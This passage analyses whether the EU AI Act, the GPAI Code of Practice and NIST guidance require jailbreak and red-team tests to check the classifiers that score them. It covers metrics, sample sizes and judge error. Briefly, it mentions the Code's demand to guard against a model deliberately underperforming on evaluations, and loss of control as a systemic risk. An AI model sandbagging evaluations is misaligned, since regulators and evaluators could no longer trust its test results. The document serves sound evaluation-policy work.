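The Act leaves these matters open on purpose, as EU product-safety laws normally do. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that this works less well for AI than for lifts or machinery, because measuring an AI system's performance involves value judgments at each step. They identify four such judgments and illustrate their consequences with a system that detects melanoma, a skin cancer.

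The first is the choice of metric. One melanoma app is advertised as 99.8% accurate, but melanoma is so rare that a system that never detected it could score about the same. Likewise, a safety classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.8% accurate on a set with 2 unsafe responses in 1,000. Plain accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm, and precision ignores missed cancers. A developer can instead give the two types of error different weights. According to the paper, this is ethically controversial too, because it assumes that a patient's death can be traded at some rate against the efficiency of a health service.

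A developer with several metrics then has to decide whether to combine them. The F-score, for example, merges precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) into one number, using a parameter to set the emphasis on each. The emphasis doesn't change in proportion to the parameter, so an outsider who sees only the final score will struggle to work out how much a missed cancer counted. The paper recommends separate figures. The same advice applies to a test that measures both harmful responses and refusals of harmless requests, because a system could offset dangerous answers in a combined score by being more helpful elsewhere. Annex IV requires separate figures for groups of people but does not explicitly require them for each metric.

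The third choice is how to construct the test set and estimate uncertainty. If a melanoma set contains several images of each patient, it may be better to split the data by patient, because images of one person resemble each other and the developer wants to know how the system will do on new patients. The same problem arises when a red-team test sends thousands of variations of one request. A hundred requests with a thousand variations each provide much weaker evidence about new requests than 100,000 independent requests would.

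Developers also try to match the makeup of the real population, but according to the paper, they can get each characteristic right and still get the combinations wrong. A melanoma dataset might have the right share of women and of Black patients but very few Black women. Similarly, a safety test could have enough prompts in Hindi and enough about financial advice, but hardly any Hindi prompts about financial advice.

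The fourth choice is the threshold at which a score becomes good enough. Article 9(8) requires the provider to set this threshold before testing, but does not explain how to choose a suitable one.

The paper uses melanoma as its example partly because it simplifies the analysis. Developers compare such a system's predictions with labels they already trust, so they hardly need to ask who scores the output. Free text has no such label until a person or a classifier supplies one. A safety test therefore involves a fifth choice, the classifier, which affects the other four because every metric, confidence interval and comparison with a threshold depends on its labels. If the classifier is inaccurate, a provider could make the paper's four choices carefully, document them fully, and still get a meaningless result.

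### A 5% limit and an unchecked classifier

Suppose a company sells a system that marks school essays and answers pupils' questions about their marks. Assessing pupils is one of the education uses in Annex III, so the system is high-risk. Before testing, the company writes down that at most 5% of the system's responses to adversarial messages may be unsafe. It sends 1,000 messages and scores the responses with a keyword classifier that nobody has compared with human labels. The classifier flags 40 responses, so the company records a failure rate of 4%, files the report and puts the system on the market.

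The 40 flags could have come from very different systems, and the company has no way of knowing which kind it has. If the classifier catches half the real failures and wrongly flags 1% of the safe responses, there were about 61 real failures, a rate of 6.1%, which is over the limit. If it catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the safe responses, there were about 23, which is well within the limit.

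On a literal reading, the company has complied with Article 9(8). Before selling the system, it tested it against a metric (the share of responses that this classifier flags) and a threshold, both defined in advance. Its file names the metric and gives a reason for using it. No clause required the company to check the classifier. Article 10 sets quality requirements for data, so the legislators evidently knew how to demand quality in test materials. The company could also argue that an authority should not penalise it for breaking an unwritten rule.

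The contrary reading relies on Article 9(6), which requires testing to "ensure" compliance. A result consistent with a rate of either 2.3% or 6.1% cannot ensure that a 5% limit has been met. The metric must also be appropriate to the system's purpose. The company wanted to limit unsafe responses, but the share of flagged responses measures those only if someone knows roughly how the classifier errs. Without that knowledge, the company also cannot properly judge under Article 9(5) whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

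The second reading makes better sense of the Act, because the first would let a provider score its test with almost anything. But even the second, stricter reading sets no minimum reliability for a classifier. It implies that the provider has to know something about the classifier's errors, but the Act doesn't specify how many responses to check, who should label them, or what level of error is too high. A company that checked 50 responses and found mediocre agreement could claim to have complied. The Act may contain the looser kind of standard, a duty to check the classifier and explain the result, but lawyers would have to piece that together from "ensure", "appropriate" and point 4 of Annex IV. No authority or court has yet had to choose between the readings.

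### Article 43: who checks the provider's work

The conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, determines whether anyone raises the question before sale. Article 43 gives few providers a choice between self-assessment and assessment by an outside body, though people often describe it as offering one.

For most uses in Annex III, including education, employment and public services, the provider reviews its own quality management system and technical file, and no outside body takes part. The essay-marking company would therefore be the only one to assess its classifier until a market surveillance authority examined it.

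Only providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, have this choice, and only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them, common specifications. A biometric provider that has applied neither must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments. No harmonised standard on accuracy exists yet, so a biometric provider would currently have to use a notified body.

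Products under Annex I follow the assessment procedure in their own product law, which often but not always involves a notified body. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states in its recitals that manufacturers may still rely on harmonised standards instead of using a notified body, where their product law allows it, when the product contains a high-risk AI system. The amendment also lets notified bodies working under those product laws assess high-risk AI systems, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for these products begin. The bodies can apply for designation under the AI Act at any time.

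Under the procedure in Annex VII of the Act, a notified body examines the technical file, can demand more evidence or tests, and must run adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's. An assessor who understood the problem could refuse to accept a failure rate until the provider had checked the classifier against human labels. But assessors have no instruction to do this, and two of them could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same file.

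### The accuracy standard that does not exist yet

A harmonised standard is the natural place for a rule on classifier error. According to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies, such standards can give a presumption of conformity with any of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

Delays to the standards are a main reason why the duties on high-risk systems were postponed. The European Parliament and Council moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for Annex I systems. They explained that delays to the standards, and to the national bodies responsible for governance and assessment, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the remaining standards aren't ready.

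One standard is finished, and it covers quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard published in support of the Act. According to *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation, it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The standard deals with how a provider organises its work, so even a company that follows it fully gets no presumption that its system is accurate enough under Article 15.

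The original plan covered accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of a standard called the AI trustworthiness framework, or prEN 18229 (the prefix marks a draft). Serbia's standards institute, ISS, still lists that version in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), with a comment period that closed on 6 January 2026. The joint committee, JTC 21, has since rearranged the series, making accuracy Part 4 and robustness Part 5. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), on Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and none on accuracy or robustness. The German standards body, DIN, began its projects for both on 4 August 2026, according to its pages on Part 4 and Part 5, and lists no draft of the accuracy part.

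The change of numbering can mislead readers looking up these documents. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page for Part 2 still has "Accuracy and robustness" in the title, but the abstract is about transparency. That project began in September 2025 and its draft is dated January 2027, about 16 months later. If Part 4 took as long, its first draft would appear in December 2027, when the Annex III duties begin. This estimate is rough, because the rearrangement probably slowed Part 2 down and the committee can reuse work from the earlier combined text. Still, the accuracy standard looks unlikely to be finished by then. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, which is the obvious place for detail on Article 9, was also still in development in July.

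Little is public about what Part 4 will contain. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, it will provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for accuracy of AI systems" in any sector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, writing when accuracy and robustness still shared a document, describe a framework for selecting, measuring and validating accuracy metrics and documenting the results. A requirement to validate a metric could easily extend to the classifier that produces it. Two more specialised documents are also coming, one on evaluating computer vision systems and one on evaluating systems that process language. The second is more relevant to scoring text.

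The paper argues that these standards are unlikely to contain numbers, because standards committees tend to avoid hard value judgments, AI systems have too many uses for one threshold, and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates. It predicts that the standards will instead tell providers which steps to follow and leave the difficult choices to them. This is convincing for the system's own pass mark, since a failure rate that is acceptable for a system that marks essays would be absurd for a medical device. It is less convincing for the classifier, because a standard could limit the classifier's error without deciding how safe a system must be, just as rules on weighing scales limit a scale's error without deciding how much anything should weigh. But people have to agree on what counts as unsafe before anyone can measure the classifier's error, so a numerical limit would probably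 be easier to defend for overt harms such as violence than for financial advice.

Outsiders also have limited influence over what the committee decides. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the Commission was doing too little to make the private bodies' drafting of the standards transparent, inclusive and accountable. The decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that the standards undergo a meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them. It also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency, and suggested how. Two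 days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) put that request in its headline.

StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* page is still inviting specialists in either subject to join the JTC 21 working groups. The period before the first draft of Part 4 is probably the best time to argue that the European accuracy standard should cover the classifier as well as the system.

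## What the EU AI Act requires of tests on general-purpose models

Most published jailbreak tests concern chatbots and the language models behind them, which the rules on high-risk systems seldom cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The model behind a chatbot is a general-purpose model because it can perform a wide range of tasks, and a separate part of the Act sets duties for its provider. The two phrases that Failure-First's memo attributes to the Act concern high-risk systems, so they do not apply to these duties.

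Providers of any general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them for that risk. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and could spread widely. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations) has systemic risk. The two small models that produced most of the responses in Failure-First's March check are far below that level, so these rules don't require their developers to test them.

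### Article 55 and its unnamed protocols

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page.

This is more promising than the wording of Article 9. A standardised protocol for a jailbreak test would presumably fix the scoring method as well as the inputs, and "tools" could well include the classifier. A provider that scored its tests with a list of refusal phrases would struggle to argue that the list reflected the state of the art. But the state of the art is only a relative standard. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four model judges did little better than guessing on the Best-of-N responses. For a test like that,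 a classifier could be as good as any available and still give a very inaccurate count.

Article 55 doesn't designate an evaluation protocol, and neither does the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models or the 2026 amendment to the Act. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, wrote that no standards yet existed to promote the quality of evaluations of general-purpose models. The July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES, the international network on AI measurement, is voluntary and excludes red-team tests. For now, providers have to choose their own protocols. The Act allows them to rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published.

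### What the Code of Practice requires of an evaluation

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers Article 55. Companies that sign the Code commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. The assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but a test of whether a chatbot gives careless financial advice would probably fall outside the assessment.

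Evaluations in a full assessment must meet the requirements of Appendix 3, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces. The first requirement is "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts.

Internal validity means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible" in the test setting and free from methodological shortcomings. External validity means that they are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. Reproducibility is not evidence of accuracy. A keyword classifier returns the same results on every run, including the same errors, so it does better on this criterion than a model judge whose answers vary.

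Signatories must also use state-of-the-art elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything the model can do. They have to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Evaluations must assess how well safeguards hold up under jailbreaking. For these tests, the elicitation requirement favours many attempts per request, which gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm.

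The people who run the evaluations need technical skill and knowledge of the risk, for example a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Signatories must also engage qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already assessed or on the market before the Code, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

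### Whether any measure covers classifier error

No measure in the Code limits the error rate of automated scoring or explicitly requires signatories to check a classifier against human labels. The drafters deliberately left out numbers and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and stated that none should be expected in the final version.

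The definition of internal validity comes closest. A classifier that wrongly flags a large share of safe responses is a methodological shortcoming, and its results are not as accurate as scientifically possible if a better classifier is available. The glossary also gives examples of how a signatory might demonstrate internal validity, though it may choose other methods. It could use large enough samples, inspect outputs in detail, or repeat the test while varying parts of it, which could include the judge's prompt. It could also report how far human annotators agree, to guard against biased labels. But agreement between annotators measures only how consistent people are with one another, and a test scored entirely by software has no annotators to compare.

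The Code's rules on safety margins cover measurement error. A signatory that decides whether a risk is acceptable must leave a margin for uncertainties in its assessment, such as the accuracy of similar past assessments. If it treats a new model as similarly safe to an older one, based partly on benchmark scores, the margin must be wide enough to cover measurement errors. A signatory cannot sensibly choose the size of that margin without estimating the error, so there is a good argument that signatories have to measure how their classifiers err. This is still an inference, though the argument is stronger than the equivalent one for high-risk systems.

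The Code weakens these requirements by exempting the "lighter-touch" evaluations that signatories run between full assessments, at set points in the model's development, from Appendix 3. Its only example is automated evaluations. An automated test in a full assessment still has to meet the appendix, but a signatory could use a poor classifier in the lighter tests that help it decide whether to assess the model more thoroughly. If the classifier misses a failure, the more thorough assessment could happen later than it should.

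The Code also requires evaluation teams to have the engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that could make a model look less capable than it is. This usefully counters developers' habit of re-examining only bad scores. The Code has no matching instruction about errors that could make a model look more capable than it is.

### Five samples per evaluation

Signatories send the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must describe how they conducted and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples.

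Five samples can illustrate a test, but they are too few to check its scoring. In the earlier worked example, the classifier misjudged 100 of 1,000 responses. Five random responses would include at least one of these errors about 41% of the time, but would include one of the five missed failures only about 2.5% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing a missed failure, the Office would need roughly 450 of the 1,000 responses, or about 600 from a much larger test with the same rate of missed failures. The list of required samples also mentions only inputs and outputs, so a signatory could leave out the classifier's verdicts. The Office could still label the responses itself, but it would have to ask for the verdicts to find out which ones the classifier got wrong.

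Outsiders will see less, because signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and these need only describe the results at a high level. But signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, again with an exception for similarly safe models. These evaluators could run the same type of test with a different classifier. A signatory normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

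### What signing the Code changes

The Code is voluntary, and providers who do not sign it can show compliance by other appropriate means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Signatories can use the Code as a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Office can assess them against it. Under the Code, however, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory could follow every measure and still breach Article 55.

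The 2026 amendment clarified the Code's legal status. The European Parliament and Council explained in its recitals that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", whereas a harmonised standard can. They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that puts a law into practice. The Commission now assesses whether a code adequately covers the duties and publishes its assessment. An error limit added to the Code would therefore give signatories a clear target, but the Commission could not make it binding on everyone by approving the Code.

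### The taskforce that was to write the standards

Paskov and colleagues, mostly researchers at the think tank RAND, had proposed another solution in 2024, an EU taskforce of independent researchers that would write evaluation standards and keep them up to date. It would sit within either the scientific panel or the advisory forum that the Act had created. They argued that the field was changing too quickly for fixed rules, and that a rigid standard could do more harm than no standard.

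They proposed four criteria for evaluations: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The first three are now in Appendix 3 of the Code, which defines reproducibility in almost the same words as they did. The paper was addressed partly to the Code's drafters, so it may well have influenced them, although it took its definition of reproducibility from an earlier source. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) then compiled suggested practices that may promote the same three criteria.

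The Code's definition of rigour omits the fourth criterion, portability, which means that different organisations can easily run and assess the same evaluation on their own equipment. Portability matters for scoring because, as Paskov and colleagues point out, at least three parties may evaluate a model under the Act: the provider, the AI Office, and independent experts working for the Office. If each uses its own classifier, their results may differ even when the model behaves the same way. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison of judges shows how large the difference can be. A portable evaluation would include the classifier, its prompt and its cutoff.

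Neither the Code nor the 2026 amendment creates the taskforce. The amendment requires that the AI Office have adequate resources, but it doesn't assign any outside body to maintain evaluation standards.

### The Commission's own evaluations

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

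Under Article 92, the Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to test it. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says the request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. More detailed rules came into force on 10 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lists what they cover, including technical access, the selection of experts, and the provider's rights in proceedings that may end in a fine. The list does not include a method for testing a model or scoring its responses.

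The Commission therefore faces the same problem as the providers. If it makes a preliminary finding that a model fails too often, the provider can see the file and respond in writing. An obvious defence would be that the Commission's classifier had mislabelled many responses as failures. To answer this, the Commission would need human labels for a sample of the responses. It may not have many people to provide them. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit.

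The 2026 amendment also puts the AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, including the best-known chatbots. For these systems, the Office can order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. The Office could use this power to make the company keep every response from a safety test, along with the classifier's verdict on each, and could then rescore a sample itself.

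### The ban on intimate and child abuse images

The same amendment raises the question of reliability more directly by banning AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers these systems whether or not they are high-risk.

For a system that is not intended to produce such images, the ban on sale has two conditions. The output must be a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it, a phrase that appears in both the article and the recitals. Recital 12 lists content classification, filtering, refusal training and limits on use among the possible safeguards. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they are in line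 with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. "Sufficiently reduce" allows for some images to get through, but the amendment does not specify how many.

"Demonstrably" implies evidence, and the natural evidence is a test in which the provider tries to generate the banned images, using tricks that ordinary users are likely to try, and counts the successes. If a classifier that catches every banned image finds none in 3,000 independent attempts, the provider can conclude with 95% confidence that the true success rate for such attempts is below about 0.1%. If the classifier catches only half the banned images, that limit rises to about 0.2%. Whether either rate is low enough depends partly on how many people will try to generate such images.

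The provider also has to score the test with something other than the filter it is testing. Suppose a system produces 1,000 banned images during a test and its filter blocks 950. If the provider uses the same filter to score the other 50, the filter will probably pass them all again, and the provider will report a perfect result. A different classifier, or a person, might find most of them. The mistake is easy to make because a company with a good image classifier will naturally want to use it for both jobs.

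The ban defines a failure much more precisely than Article 9 or Article 55. The European Parliament and Council specify which body parts count as intimate, and exclude cartoonish depictions and edits that expose no more than the original. This should help people label images consistently. Consent is harder to label because an image doesn't show whether the person in it agreed, so testers have to settle that in advance by their choice of inputs.

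Assembling labelled examples of child abuse material may itself be a crime. Recital 13 allows for red-teaming and evaluation to check compliance with the ban, but only where national law provides a defence. A provider may therefore be unable to build the reference set it needs to measure its classifier's errors, and might have to rely on an authorised body to measure them.

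## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks organisations to measure

The AI Risk Management Framework goes further than the AI Act in one respect: it calls on organisations to evaluate their measurements as well as their AI systems. NIST, the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, released the framework on 26 January 2023 after several public drafts. It has no legal force of its own. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as "intended for voluntary use", and NIST does not certify anyone against it or penalise anyone for ignoring it.

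The framework groups its recommendations under four functions, called GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE. If a bank wants to release a chatbot for its customers, it decides under GOVERN who is responsible for the chatbot and how much risk to accept. Under MAP, it works out who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong. MEASURE covers the tests and other assessments of those risks, and MANAGE covers what the bank does about the results, such as fixing or withdrawing the chatbot. MEASURE has 22 numbered items, each of which describes an outcome in a sentence or two and leaves the organisation to decide how to achieve it.

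### The items that bear on scoring

The introduction to MEASURE recommends testing before deployment and regularly afterwards, with "associated measures of uncertainty". A tester could easily take "uncertainty" to mean sampling error alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, the failure rate measured by the classifier was 14%, but the true rate was 5%. A 95% confidence interval around the measured rate runs from about 12% to 16%, so the bank could follow the recommendation and still publish a range that excludes the true rate.

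Under item 1.1, the organisation chooses metrics for the risks it identified under MAP, starting with the most significant, and documents any risks that it will not or cannot measure. For the bank, bad financial advice would be among the most significant. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared model judges and found that, in English, they agreed no better than chance on whether such advice was safe, so the bank might have to record that it cannot yet measure this risk automatically. That would be more honest than reporting a percentage from an unchecked judge. But the bank makes that decision, and an organisation that already has a score is unlikely to conclude that it has measured nothing. Under item 1.2, organisations should also regularly reassess whether their metrics are appropriate, taking account of reported errors.

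Item 1.3 calls for regular assessments to involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, "and/or" independent assessors, so a colleague from another team is enough. Organisations need to consult outside experts, users and affected communities only as far as their own risk tolerance requires. The item does not require the reviewer to relabel any responses. Reading the bank's test report and a few flagged responses would count as a review, but the reviewer would learn nothing about the failures that the classifier missed.

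Under item 2.1, the organisation documents its test sets, its metrics and "details about the tools used", which clearly include the classifier. This is more explicit than Annex IV of the AI Act, where readers have to infer a duty to describe the classifier from the duty to justify the metrics. However, the framework does not list useful details such as the classifier's version, prompt and cutoff, so a bank that wrote only "scored by a language model" could say it had documented the tool.

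Item 2.5 calls for evidence that the system is "valid and reliable", and for a record of how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which the organisation developed the technology. Both terms describe the chatbot being tested. The framework takes its definition of validation from an international standard, which requires objective evidence that a product meets the requirements for its intended use. If that evidence consists of automated scores, its objectivity depends on the objectivity of the scoring. The framework also recommends that measures of accuracy consider false positive and false negative rates, but these are again the rates for the system under test.

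Item 2.6, on safety, calls for the organisation to demonstrate that the system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. (Item 2.7, on security and resilience, covers some jailbreak tests.) The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so the bank chooses its own pass mark, as a provider does under Article 9 of the AI Act. An unchecked classifier undermines that pass mark in the same way as it does under Article 9.

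### Whether item 2.13 already calls for a check of the classifier

Under item 2.13, organisations should evaluate and document the "effectiveness of the employed TEVV metrics and processes", where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An attack success rate is a metric, and scoring responses with a classifier is part of the process that produces it. If most of the responses the classifier flags are safe, the metric is not an effective measure of unsafe ones, and an organisation can find this out only by comparing the classifier's verdicts with more reliable ones. On this reading, any organisation that follows item 2.13 has to validate its classifier.

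The explanation that accompanies the item, reproduced on myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.13* page, supports this reading. It warns that people can oversimplify or game measurements, and that metrics may "inadvertently reflect factors unrelated to the target function". A keyword classifier that reacts to a polite opening is an example. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, reads MEASURE in much the same way. Its *Framing the Risk Management Framework* summarises part of the function as a recommendation to assess test procedures and metrics regularly and make sure they work.

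On a weaker reading, "effectiveness" could mean that a metric is useful to management, for instance because it led the developers to fix something. The Playbook, NIST's companion guide to the framework, suggests reviewing whether metrics help to sustain improvements in the system and whether users and affected communities find them acceptable. A committee could complete this review in an afternoon without reading any of the system's responses. It could truthfully record that the attack success rate had fallen since the last quarter, that the developers had found the metric helpful, and that the organisation would keep using it.

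The stronger reading is more convincing for a test scored by software, because a metric that doesn't track a risk can't help an organisation manage that risk. Even so, item 2.13 leaves three questions unanswered.

One choice is what to judge the classifier against. The bank could use human labels, use a second model as Failure-First did with Claude Haiku 4.5, or recheck only the flagged responses.

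The item also sets no level that the classifier has to reach. It calls for an evaluation, and a bad result is still a result. If the bank found that only 20% of the flagged responses were real failures, wrote this down and carried on using the same classifier, it would have followed the wording exactly. (It might then have trouble with item 2.6, since a known error of that size weakens any claim to have demonstrated safety.)

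Item 2.13 calls only for the evaluation to be documented. The introduction to MEASURE recommends "an open and transparent process", but no item obliges the bank to give the evaluation to customers, a regulator or the public. A buyer who sees the failure rate may never learn that the bank has documented how unreliable that rate is.

Failure-First's memo is therefore right that the framework calls for measurement without prescribing a method. However, the framework does contain about half of the looser kind of minimum standard, because it includes a voluntary check on the measurement but no duty to disclose the result.

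### What the Playbook and the Generative AI Profile add

The Playbook lists suggested actions for each item in the framework. The most relevant, under item 2.5, is to document how the organisation assesses construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to measure. A search for missing refusal phrases has poor construct validity as a test for harmful content. The Playbook also suggests using confidence intervals and similar methods to describe the variation in a system's results. NIST does not expect anyone to follow the whole Playbook.

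The Generative AI Profile, which NIST published on 26 July 2024, is more specific. It applies the framework to systems that generate text, images and other content, describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions against them. Item 2.13 suggests creating "measurement error models" for metrics used before deployment, to demonstrate the construct validity of each metric. Organisations would measure or estimate, and document, any bias and statistical variance in their metrics. They would draw on expert knowledge for complex social concepts such as hateful content.

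A measurement error model describes how a measured value depends on the true one. The earlier formula for the reported failure rate is a simple example. To use it, the bank must estimate the classifier's sensitivity and specificity from a set of responses with trusted labels. So a company that carries out this action properly will have validated its classifier. Of the EU and NIST texts discussed so far, this action is the closest to a direct instruction to validate a classifier. But it doesn't include a minimum sample size, an acceptable error rate or a duty to publish the error model, and NIST presents it as one suggestion among many, not all of which apply to every organisation.

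The Profile also cautions that jailbreak tests may not systematically assess whether a system is valid or reliable. This caution mainly concerns the inputs and the gap between the laboratory and ordinary use, but it applies equally to the scoring.

### NIST AI 800-2 and model judges

Neither the framework nor the Profile explains how to use a model judge. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began to fill this gap on 30 January 2026 with the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. The draft is meant mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, and NIST says it reflects CAISI's experience of evaluating advanced models with leading US companies. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

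NIST describes these practices as preliminary, and in its call for comments it asked which were established and which were still emerging. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a group of civil rights and civil society organisations praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and asked NIST to expand it. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since comments closed in March. In July, the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the draft.

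That guidance builds on AI 800-2 and refers readers to it for more detail on scoring. Where software cannot check an answer directly, the guidance recommends a model judge with a detailed rubric, validated against human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges or rubrics, calculating how far they agree, and combining human and automated scores statistically. It advises evaluators to keep the logs of both the judge and the model under test, so that others can later see how the judge reached a verdict. It also advises them to consider how complex the responses are when weighing judges whose answers vary from run to run against simpler rules.

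The Network advises evaluators to adjust their methods on different data from those they use for the final result. The same ought to apply to the judge. If a tester rewrites a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with 200 human labels, that agreement will overstate how well the judge does on new responses. The Network also expects evaluators to justify automating a test, because automation tends to favour what software can score easily over what evaluators want to know. For example, an automated test may count refusal phrases instead of harmful content.

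One principle the guidance takes from AI 800-2 is comparability, which means scoring every model's output with the same criteria, rubrics and graders. Using the same graders avoids the large differences that Khan and Hadfield-Menell found between judges. The comparison can still be unfair, because one classifier can err at different rates on different systems, as it did in Failure-First's experiment with defences.

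The guidance sets no minimum agreement with human labels, so a judge that agreed with people 60% of the time would still have completed the recommended validation. It also doesn't specify how many responses to check, and the representative sample it recommends will contain few failures if failures are rare. If 2% of responses are unsafe, a representative sample of 200 will contain about four unsafe responses. A judge that caught all four could still have a true sensitivity as low as 40%, at the 95% confidence level, so an evaluator could follow the guidance fully and learn very little about how many failures the judge misses.

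AI 800-2 focuses on what models can do, although NIST notes that many of its practices also apply to other aspects of behaviour, such as robustness. Neither AI 800-2 nor the Network's guidance was written for jailbreak tests, but people scoring those tests can reasonably use the advice on judges.

CAISI said it expected to produce voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation, and NIST has since published several more documents, including NIST AI 800-3, on statistical models for test results. In August 2026 NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft, NIST AI 200-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft released in November, covers measuring how much a system improves what people can do and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a presidential order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies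 to use in place of "artificial intelligence" (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, so the draft is still about AI.

### The case for neutrality, and the objection to it

NIST deliberately avoids setting thresholds. In the framework, it recommends that people use their own judgment when choosing metrics and the "precise threshold values" for them, because the framework applies to any sector and any use, from medical imaging to customer service, and no single error rate would suit them all. NIST takes the same approach in its newer Metrology Center, a collection of measurement methods and tools. It encourages organisations to pick whatever strengthens their own testing, and states that listing a method does not mean NIST endorses it or considers it suitable.

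The pace of change gives NIST another good reason not to prescribe a method. If it had required a particular classifier in January 2023, testers would now be using an obsolete one. A developer who knew exactly which judge would score a model could also train the model to score well with that judge. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a NIST draft on testing discusses Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

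The objection is that accepting any method means accepting any score. Khan and Hadfield-Menell got unsafe rates of 97% and about 12% for the same responses by using different judges. Two companies could each adopt a different one of these judges, document it under item 2.1 and report their results, and a customer would conclude that one product was about eight times as dangerous as the other. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the AI governance researcher Miranda Bogen said that people often cannot see how organisations carry out their measurements, and that it is often unclear whether the metrics are the right ones. She also recognised the need to balance consistent measurement with flexibility for different contexts.

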